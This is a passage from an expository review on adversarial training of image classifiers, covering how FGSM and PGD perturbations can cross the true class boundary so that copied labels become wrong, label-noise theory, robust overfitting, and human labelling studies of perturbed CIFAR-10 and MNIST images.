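# Mislabelled inputs in adversarial training when perturbations cross the decision boundary, and the proposed fixes

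## Adversarial training, loss-based perturbations and the two decision boundaries

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images into classes, to withstand small deliberate changes to those inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each image to make the model do as badly as possible on it, and the model then learns from the altered image. The altered image keeps the original's label, which is correct as long as the image still shows the same thing.

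Adversarial training is meant to protect models against adversarial examples, which researchers first described in deep neural networks in 2013. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The change was too small to see, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, put the photograph in a different class.

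They attributed this to neural networks behaving too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by $\epsilon m n$. These changes all have the same sign, so across thousands of pixels they can add up to a large change even when $\epsilon$ is small.

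### The training objective and the copied label

Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small, where $x$ is an input, $y$ its label and the loss a number that grows as the model gives the label less probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training in the form that most later work starts from:

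$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ until that loss is low. The allowed set $S$ is usually an ε-ball, which contains every $\delta$ whose size is at most the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The ball is a box around the image if size means the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and round if it means Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm).

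Adversarial training computes the loss on $x+\delta$ but uses the label $y$, inherited from $x$. No step checks whether $y$ is still correct for $x+\delta$. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this in 2014. They compared adversarial training to active learning, in which a person labels new points that the model selects, but with the person replaced by a rule that ["copies labels from nearby points"].

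Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction that increases the loss, and FGSM moves the pixel the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ (pixel values run from 0 to 1) gave one undefended network an error rate of 89.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate of a network of the same kind to 17.9%.

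Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, of size $\alpha$, and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The starting point is often a random point in the allowed region. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses common baseline settings of ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. With these settings, a pixel that starts at its original value and whose gradient keeps its sign reaches its limit after four steps and stays there for the other six. After the last step, the training algorithm updates the parameters as usual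 on the pair $(x', y)$, then computes perturbations for the next batch against the updated model.

PGD seems to get close to the highest loss that gradient methods can reach. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were close together, with no outliers far above the rest. This result doesn't establish whether the highest loss is the right target.

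### Datasets, budgets and measures

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The usual perturbation budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. The attack must be specified because a weak one makes any model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to address this problem. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that tune their own step size, a nearest-boundary attack named FAB, and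 Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard.

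Robust models are still less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary models. The CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 82–94% clean accuracy and 27–64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while an ordinary reference model has 99.44% clean accuracy. The ten RobustBench models that *Auto-ART* (2026) selected have robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%.

### Attacks that raise the loss and attacks that look for the boundary

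FGSM and PGD produce loss-based perturbations. They have a fixed budget and push the loss as high as it will go within it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the first-order arithmetic for an $\ell_\infty$ budget: the best achievable loss is about $L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$, where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That expression keeps growing with $\epsilon$, so a loss-based attack has no reason to leave budget unspent, even after the model's prediction has changed. (Some later training methods stop PGD at that moment.)

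Distance-based attacks have a different target, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, which predicts by the sign of $f$. There the nearest point of the boundary has an exact formula. In the $\ell_2$ norm the perturbation is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w .$$

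For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the model as linear at the current point, moves the input to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. With several classes, it computes the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves toward the closest. Finally, it enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the image just over the boundary.

For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM and the $\ell_\infty$ version of DeepFool change the pixels in the same direction but by different amounts. FGSM moves each pixel by $\epsilon$, while DeepFool moves each pixel by the image's $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary, $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_1$. If that distance is 2/255 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, DeepFool stops at the boundary and FGSM ends up 6/255 beyond it.

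The gap was also large on real networks. For one undefended CIFAR-10 network from 2015, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's length (treating both as vectors). FGSM's averaged 12%, even with the smallest $\epsilon$ that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

DeepFool tends to overshoot a little because it accepts the first boundary point it reaches. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, corrected this with FAB. At each step, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the approximate boundary and moves to a weighted mix of the two, which keeps the search near the original. Once it crosses the boundary, it shrinks the perturbation by a tenth and looks for a closer crossing. Unlike PGD, which needs a new run for each perturbation budget, FAB can estimate robust accuracy at every budget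 $\epsilon$ from a single run, by counting an image as a failure if it found a crossing within $\epsilon$.

### Raising the loss without changing the prediction

A loss-based attack can go far past the boundary. It can also miss a boundary that is within reach. Robey and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that has two input numbers and three classes, with scores

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1).$$

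The input is $(0,-1)$, the correct class is class 1, and the budget is $\epsilon = 0.8$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice, which equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class. Working the example through gives these values:

| Perturbation | Scores | Probabilities | Loss | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 0) | 58%, 21%, 21% | 0.55 | 1 |
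| (0, 0.8), the loss maximiser | (0.2, 0, 0) | 38%, 31%, 31% | 0.97 | 1 |
| (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 40%, 15%, 45% | 0.92 | 3 |

The perturbation with the highest loss leaves the prediction correct, while another of the same size fools the model at a lower loss. This can happen because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how the rest is divided among the other classes. The first perturbation gives class 1, the correct class, a probability of 38%, but the model still predicts it because the other classes split the rest evenly. The second gives class 1 a probability of 40%, but class 3 has most of the rest, so the model predicts class 3. DeepFool's formula finds the nearest boundary point at perturbation (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71, which is within the budget.

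With two classes, the prediction flips exactly where the loss passes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the loss alone shows whether the prediction is correct. With $K > 2$ classes, a loss below $\log 2$ guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above $\log K$ guarantees a wrong one, but between these values the prediction may be either. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this range runs from 0.69 to 2.30.

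Robey and colleagues fix this by maximising a quantity that does track the prediction, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. They do this separately for each wrong class and keep the largest result. If that result is positive, the attack has found a misclassified point. If the true maximum is zero or below, no wrong class outscores the correct one anywhere in the ball.

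This difference also appears outside toy examples. Across the 43 models in one of Croce and Hein's comparisons, average robust accuracy was 54.84% when a well-tuned PGD attack maximised cross-entropy and 50.42% when it maximised a score difference of this kind. The cross-entropy attack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by more than four points on average. But part of that gap also arises because the cross-entropy gradient of very confident models rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

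In training, the gain looks smaller than the theory might suggest. Robey and colleagues trained one network against ten-step PGD and another against their own ten-step attack. At each network's best checkpoint, robust accuracy under a strong PGD variant was 44.36% for the PGD-trained network and 44.32% for theirs. At the end of training, their network did better, with 44.12% against 42.62%, because their method largely avoided robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy when adversarial training runs too long.

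### The model boundary and the true boundary

The decision boundaries discussed so far have all been models' boundaries. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines such a boundary as the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, and an input's margin as its distance to the nearest point on the boundary. In the paper's experiments on three image datasets, ordinary training moved the boundary steadily closer to the images, and adversarial training mostly prevented this.

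The true boundary is the surface where the correct class changes, as judged by an ideal labeller or a careful human. It has no formula, it doesn't move during training, and it is blurry in places because people disagree about some images. The FAB paper uses "true decision boundary" differently, to mean the model's actual boundary rather than its linear approximation.

A perturbation may cross one boundary, both or neither. Suppose the input is a grey patch with brightness 0.40 and the label "dark". Anything above 0.50 is really "light". The attack raises the brightness. Model A switches to "light" at 0.45 and model B only at 0.60.

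| Boundary crossed | Grey patch | Inherited label | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | model A, brightness 0.43 | right | useful but mild: widens the margin |
| the model's only | model A, brightness 0.48 | right | useful: corrects a real mistake |
| the true one only | model B, brightness 0.55 | wrong | strengthens a mistake the model already makes |
| both | model A, brightness 0.55 | wrong | pushes the model away from a correct answer |

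An attack aims to push an input across the model's decision boundary, and adversarial training depends on such crossings. The label becomes wrong only if the input crosses the true boundary. With more than two classes, the model may still misclassify an input that has crossed both boundaries. For example, a perturbation may turn a 1 into a 7 that the model classifies as a 4, in which case both the prediction and the inherited label "1" are wrong.

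Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues encountered this problem in 2015, when they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by up to three and fine-tuned a network on the resulting images. Training on the magnified perturbations made the network less robust. They suggested that such perturbations "can really change the class of the digits", and showed a 1 that turns into a 7 as the factor grows. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured robustness, not which digits the perturbed images showed.

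Formal work mostly ignores the true boundary. Mądry and colleagues chose the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity, which amounts to assuming that no allowed perturbation crosses the true boundary. Zhao cautions that a norm ball fixes the attacker's power but is not a complete theory of perceptual similarity. The standard definition of an adversarial example compares the model's prediction on $x'$ with the label of $x$, and robust accuracy uses the same comparison. A model that still labels the 0.55 patch "dark" therefore counts as robust, while one that correctly switches to "light" counts as fooled.

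## How a perturbed input comes to carry the wrong label

Suppose two training points lie on a line, one at −1 labelled "negative" and one at +1 labelled "positive". The true boundary and the model's boundary are both at 0, so the model classifies both points correctly. A loss-based attack moves each point toward the other side by the full perturbation budget, ε. With ε = 0.8, the positive point ends at +0.2 and the negative one at −0.2, so their original labels are still right. With ε = 1.5, the positive point ends at −0.5 and the negative one at +0.5. Both have crossed the true boundary but keep their original labels, so the model's next update uses two wrong labels.

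An inherited label becomes wrong when the budget exceeds the distance to the true boundary in the direction of the attack. That direction depends on the model. If the model swapped the two classes, the same attack would move the positive point from +1 to +2.5, where "positive" is still correct. This dependence allows training on the two points to oscillate.

At ε = 1.5 the two allowed regions also overlap. The positive point can move anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 and the negative one anywhere from −2.5 to 0.5, so the same input between −0.5 and 0.5 can appear in training with both labels. No classifier can be robust on both points, and the training loss stays high.

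But a label can be wrong without any such conflict. If the negative point moves to −3 and the true boundary stays at 0, the allowed regions run from −4.5 to −1.5 and from −0.5 to 2.5, so they don't touch. A model with its boundary at −1 matches the inherited labels throughout both regions and so has perfect robust accuracy, but it misclassifies every input between −1 and 0. Inherited labels can therefore be wrong even if training images of different classes are more than 2ε apart.

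### Labels that are wrong part of the time

Most real classes have no sharp edge. Suppose instead that the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, with means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 0.25, and that the two classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input at $x$ is positive:

$$P(\text{positive}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-8x}}$$

An attack that starts from a positive input at $x = 1$ has these effects:

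| Position after the attack | Probability of "positive" | How often the inherited label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0 (true boundary) | 50% | 50% |
| −0.2 | 17% | 83% |
| −0.5 | 2% | 98% |

At 0.1 the input hasn't crossed the true boundary, so "positive" is still the most likely class. But 31% of the inputs that naturally occur at 0.1 are negative. The inherited label therefore matches the most likely class but not the full distribution. This matters in training because cross-entropy with that label pushes the model toward 100% "positive" when the correct probability is 69%.

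### The proof that copying labels creates label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They define label noise as the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. They compare two label distributions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. In the Gaussian example, the distance between the distributions at 1 and at 0.1 is 0.31.

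If the clean labels are correct, the label of $x$ follows the true distribution at $x$. Copying that label to the perturbed input $x'$ leaves its distribution unchanged, but the true distribution at $x'$ is different. The copied label and a true label at $x'$ must therefore disagree with probability at least equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions. Averaged over the training inputs, this distance is a lower limit on the label noise, apart from sampling error. For example, if each perturbation shifts a tenth of the probability to other classes, at least about a tenth of the labels will be wrong.

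What remains is to show that an attack does shift the true distribution. Dong and colleagues first consider an attacker who knows the true probability $f_y(x)$ of the label $y$ and takes one step of length ε in the direction in which it falls fastest. They bound the fall in three steps:

1. The probability falls by at least ε times its slope at $x$, minus a correction of $\tfrac12\sigma_M\varepsilon^2$ for curvature, where $\sigma_M$ is the largest curvature in the allowed region.
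2. At the nearest point where the class is certain, the slope is zero. If the curvature is at least $\sigma_m$ on the way there, the slope at $x$ is at least $\sigma_m$ times the distance to that point.
3. If the probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, that distance is at least $(1-f_y(x))/L$.

Putting these together and averaging over the training set $\mathcal{D}$ gives a bound on the noise $p_e$ in the perturbed set $\mathcal{D}'$, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

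$$p_e(\mathcal{D}') \;\ge\; \frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{2L}\,\varepsilon \;-\; \frac{\sigma_M}{4}\,\varepsilon^2 \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $q$ is the data quality, the average true probability of the given label on clean inputs. Ambiguous training images lower $q$ and so raise the guaranteed minimum noise. The last term is the sampling error for $N$ examples. It is only 0.6 percentage points for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at 95% confidence, so the other two terms matter much more. The bound could be tighter, because the proof counts only half of the fall in class $y$'s probability. The total variation distance is at least the full fall, since any probability that class $y$ loses must go to other classes.

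### Where the guarantee runs out

If the clean data are unambiguous, then $q$ equals 1, the leading term vanishes, and the theorem guarantees nothing. In the two-point example, both clean labels are certain, so the guaranteed noise is zero even though an attack with ε = 1.5 makes both inherited labels wrong.

Ignoring sampling error, the guarantee grows with ε only up to $\varepsilon = (1-q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$. Beyond that, the ε² term shrinks it, and it reaches zero at twice that budget. The real error can keep rising, as in the Gaussian example, where it climbs from 31% to 98% as the input moves further. Dong and colleagues read the theorem as showing that label noise is proportional to the budget, but a lower bound can't show that, especially one that eventually shrinks as the budget grows.

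The curvature assumptions are the weakest part. Dong and colleagues require the smallest curvature $\sigma_m$ to be positive, so the probability surface must curve upward in every direction throughout the allowed region. But the proof also uses a point where the class is certain. That point is a peak, where the surface can't curve upward. If the peak lies outside the allowed region, the curvature assumption doesn't cover the whole path to it. Treating $\sigma_m$ as the size of the curvature, whatever its sign, avoids the contradiction, but it still rules out any direction in which the probability is flat, and images have thousands of directions. The Gaussian example fails the assumptions under either reading, because its probability never reaches 1 and so has no peak.

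Real attacks follow a trained network's gradients, not the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues address this by proving that an adversarially trained network's predictions approximate the true label distribution, so an attack that shifts the predictions far enough must also shift the true distribution. They subtract the approximation errors at $x$ and $x'$ from the guaranteed shift. With ten classes, the result is positive only if $\sigma_m$ is more than 5.6 times the square of the network's steepest slope. The approximation also requires training inputs to lie close together, on the scale of the perturbation budget. If no image has another in its neighbourhood, the error term exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation.

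If an attack changes the true label distribution, copied labels still produce noise, whatever the curvature. The theorem doesn't establish how much noise there is on real images at a perturbation size of 8/255. Measuring that requires people to label perturbed images.

### Robust overfitting as a possible result of wrong labels

Dong and colleagues proposed that label noise explains robust overfitting. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.35% at the best checkpoint to 41.42% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%. They argue that the network starts to fit the wrong labels late in training, which makes its predictions on new images less reliable.

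In adversarial training, the perturbations change as the network learns. To test this with a fixed training set instead, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once each, using ten-step PGD against an already robust network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The network clearly overfitted when the perturbations were 16/255, with its test error falling and then rising, but not when the images were unperturbed.

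They also trained on images with random Gaussian noise, which doesn't push an image toward any particular class. No overfitting appeared, even at 80/255, a level they chose to make the test error comparable. So neither damaged images nor the back-and-forth between attack and model is necessary to explain the effect, and the content of the perturbations must matter. Wrong labels are a plausible cause, but nobody checked what the perturbed images showed. Adversarial perturbations might also mislead a network through patterns that people don't notice, in which case a person would still judge the label correct.

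Two more of their experiments varied the quantities in the theorem. Robust overfitting grew with the training budget, and it weakened when they trained on higher-quality images at 8/255. They measured quality by adversarially training ten networks and averaging the probability that these gave to each clean image's label. This measure selects images that a robust network learns easily, which may not be the images whose class is unambiguous.

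In the longest runs, the robust test error of a large network trained at a fixed learning rate fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and the rise, and for a small one the error fell throughout. The large network's pattern, known as epoch-wise double descent, was familiar from ordinary training, where it often requires substantial label noise. Earlier researchers had thought robust overfitting was a separate phenomenon because the error never came back down in runs of normal length. The second fall also appeared with two smoothly varying learning-rate schedules, but not within 1,000 epochs when the rate dropped in steps. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very small learning rate late in training only delays it.

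Later work gave the explanation some support. *Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) links robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of noisy labels, and also attributes the noise mainly to a mismatch between label distributions. Experiments described in a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), show that networks can memorise adversarial examples with completely random labels. Dong and colleagues' corrected labels nearly removed the overfitting, but soft labels like these would help under other explanations too.

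In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) attribute overfitting to the loss of features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help a model tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", and training penalises this when the label gives all the probability to "car". In a 200-epoch run, the model's reliance on shared features grew until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, but that reliance had dropped substantially by the end. Wei and colleagues also found that overfitting is mild at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and worse at larger budgets, and they show in a simplified model that larger budgets put more pressure on shared features. The effect of the budget therefore doesn't distinguish their explanation from label noise.

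*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) examines which training images cause overfitting by comparing training against weak attacks, which doesn't overfit, with training against strong attacks, which does. Most training images had small losses under the weak attacks, but the distribution of losses was clearly different under the strong ones.

The most direct challenge comes from Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks by six methods and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that every one of them misclassified under attack, even at its most robust checkpoint. When they built training sets with a growing share of these images, up to 20%, robust overfitting grew with it. For a much larger network the number of such images was only 1,559, from which they conclude that the cause is limited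 capacity, not corrupted data. (Larger networks also fit wrong labels more easily, so the count alone doesn't prove this.)

Their theory, however, suggests that label noise is not the only cause of robust overfitting. They analyse a small network whose training data include a few images with a feature it cannot represent. To fit those images, the network memorises their random background noise, and its robust error on new images rises to about one half. Without such images, the error goes to zero. The attack's budget in this model is too small to erase the real signal, so every inherited label is correct, yet robust overfitting still occurs.

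Wrong labels are probably one of several causes of robust overfitting, and probably contribute more at large perturbation budgets. The evidence that they matter is weaker at 8/255, where overfitting is already severe. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) regard perturbations of that size on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible and the human label as unchanged. If they are right, label noise can explain overfitting at 8/255 only in the probabilistic sense, where the most likely class stays the same but becomes less certain.

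### Why the problem grows as training succeeds

A fixed perturbation budget doesn't produce a fixed amount of label noise, because the attack changes whatever the current model relies on. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a toy model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

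With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier can use this average and ignore $x_1$. An attack with ε = 0.06 then shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves the mean of the average to about $-0.03y$, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that at this ε, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

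They also prove that adversarial training on this data leads to a classifier with 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack, for any budget below 1. Using the sign of $x_1$ alone achieves this. To fool that classifier, an attack has to change $x_1$ itself. For an input that starts with $x_1 = +1$ and the label +1, the two classifiers compare as follows:

| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
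|---|---|---|
| What it uses | average of the weak features | $x_1$ |
| Clean accuracy | 99.9% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |
| $x_1$ after an attack with ε = 1.2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Inherited label, for a person who looks only at $x_1$ | right | wrong |

For the same input and budget, whether the inherited label is right depends on which model is attacked. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that attacks on ordinary models exploit features that people ignore, while attacks on robust models change the features that people use. They are right about the direction of the attack, but the label becomes wrong only when $x_1$ passes zero, which takes a budget above 1. The perturbation in their calculation moves $x_1$ by only $2\eta$ (0.06 in this example), which weakens the strong feature without reversing it.

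The conclusion also depends on how the true label is decided. Addepalli and colleagues assume a person who looks only at $x_1$. The weak features are statistically better evidence, because together they identify the class 99.9% of the time. Under Dong and colleagues' definition, the attack on the ordinary classifier therefore makes the inherited label wrong almost every time, although a person would see no change. Human judgement is usually the one that matters for photographs, but the theorem about label noise and the toy model measure different things.

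Real networks behave much as the toy model predicts. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with large budgets on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using about 32/255 for CIFAR-10, eight times the training budget. The images made against adversarially trained networks often looked like members of another class, while those made against ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the original. Tsipras and colleagues remark that training against such strong attacks would be impossible, because perturbations of that size could change the true class.

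Addepalli and colleagues found milder cases at 16/255. One perturbed image of a frog looks partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still trains the model to label it a frog. They judged that attacks at 32/255 change the label a person would give in many cases. Both groups based these findings on example images, which show that such changes happen but not how often.

As training proceeds, the attack should therefore shift from meaningless patterns toward features that define the class, making more inherited labels wrong at the same perturbation budget. The timing fits robust overfitting, which also appears late. This is inferred from the toy model and from finished networks, not from counts of wrong labels at each stage of training. In the fixed-set experiment, Dong and colleagues generated their perturbations against a robust network, which matters because attacks on such networks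 are the most likely to change what an image shows.

Addepalli and colleagues also blame conflicting labels for the accuracy models lose when trained with large budgets. A CIFAR-10 network reached 81.12% clean accuracy with standard PGD training at 8/255, but 64.93% at 16/255. Wrong labels could well account for part of that loss, but the toy model has another cause. Its classifier drops from 99.9% to 95% clean accuracy when it switches from weak features to $x_1$, and this happens at budgets too small to change the label a person would assign by looking at $x_1$.

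## How often perturbations change the true class at the budgets in use

At 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, a strong attack on a very robust network changes or obscures the true class of roughly one in fourteen test images. That estimate comes from a small 2024 study, and the share may differ during training. At 16/255 more images become ambiguous, and at 32/255 many clearly show something else.

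### What people see in attacked images at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 93.68% clean accuracy and attacked it with AutoAttack on the 10,000 test images. The network misclassified 2,629 of them, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and rating their confidence as low or high. Afterwards the three people also labelled the clean versions.

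On average, the people chose the original class for about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 chose it for 44%. Because some correct answers were lucky guesses, Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid only if at least two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid, making up 28% of the images that the network got wrong and 7.3% of the whole test set.

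In about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people saw the class the network predicted instead of the original class, so the inherited label is wrong. The other invalid images showed no clear object, which makes their inherited labels noisy in the probabilistic sense that Dong and colleagues use.

The count could be too low, because nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network still classified as the original class, and some of those may have changed class. It could also be too high, because some images were hard to classify before the attack. The three colleagues who labelled the images had 25% lower accuracy on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which puts their clean accuracy between 85% and 89%. So roughly a third of their error rate on the attacked images was present without any attack. Three people are also a small panel, although each of them did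 at least 21% worse on the attacked images.

Adversarial training uses a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and for most of training the model is less robust than the finished network in this study. Both differences probably make changes to the true class rarer in training, but they can still happen. Bartoldson and colleagues show one example, a horse that looks like a dog, or like a mixture of the two, after the ten-step PGD attack they used for training, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

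Another informal test suggests that the problem affects more than one network. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, attacked a CIFAR-100 classifier that combines predictions from many layers and several image resolutions. Perturbations within 8/255 changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road" on one image and from "sea" to "mountain" on another. A lecture audience mostly gave the same new answers. But the audience saw only these two images and chose from a short list instead of all 100 classes, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens.

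Fort made these images while correcting an earlier attack on the same defence. That attack ran in rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. A stated budget limits the total change only if the code measures every perturbation from the original image.

### Distances between images of different classes

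The main evidence on the other side comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which searched four datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels. It measured distance by the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the four are SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

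| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

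The allowed regions around two images overlap only if the budget is more than half the distance between them. The closest CIFAR-10 training pair is 54/255 apart, so an overlap requires a budget above 27/255. At budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, no two perturbed training images with different inherited labels can be identical. Any conflict between labels at those budgets must come from the model treating similar images alike.

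Yang and colleagues also prove that this kind of separation makes perfect robust accuracy possible. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and each input is assigned to the class of the nearest image. An attack that moves an image by at most $r$ leaves it at least $r$ from every image of another class, so its original class is still the nearest, apart from ties. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in these datasets.

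That classifier is correct by the standard definition, under which the perturbed image keeps the original image's label. The proof doesn't establish what a person would see in the perturbed image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual images and not the full distribution behind them. The points between images are a separate problem, because an attack can reach them and a person can often say what they show, even though they may never occur naturally.

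The distance from an image to one of another class is an upper limit on its distance to the true boundary. Somewhere on the straight line between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, the first class must end and the second begin, so at least one of the two images loses its class within 27/255, half the distance between them. The boundary could be even closer, especially in other directions. In the earlier example of two points on a line, an inherited label became wrong even though the allowed regions didn't touch.

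### Digits that change class within the budget

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to MNIST images that alter the class a person sees, without using any model to find them.

Their automatic method starts with an image of one digit, say an 8, and searches the dataset for the most similar image of another digit. It may first rotate or shift the other digit slightly, which doesn't change its class. The aligned image then guides the perturbation. In a version that limits the number of changed pixels, the method groups the differences between the two images into clusters and applies only some of them. This can turn an 8 into a 3 by removing a few strokes. One of the researchers also changed 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

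Forty people labelled the modified digits, which were mixed with an equal number of unmodified ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a class other than the original.

| Change to the image | Images whose class changed for people |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| automatic, about 26 pixels changed on average when successful | 55% |
| automatic, every pixel within 0.3 | 21% |
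| by hand, every pixel within 0.3 | 26% |
| automatic, every pixel within 0.4 | 37% |
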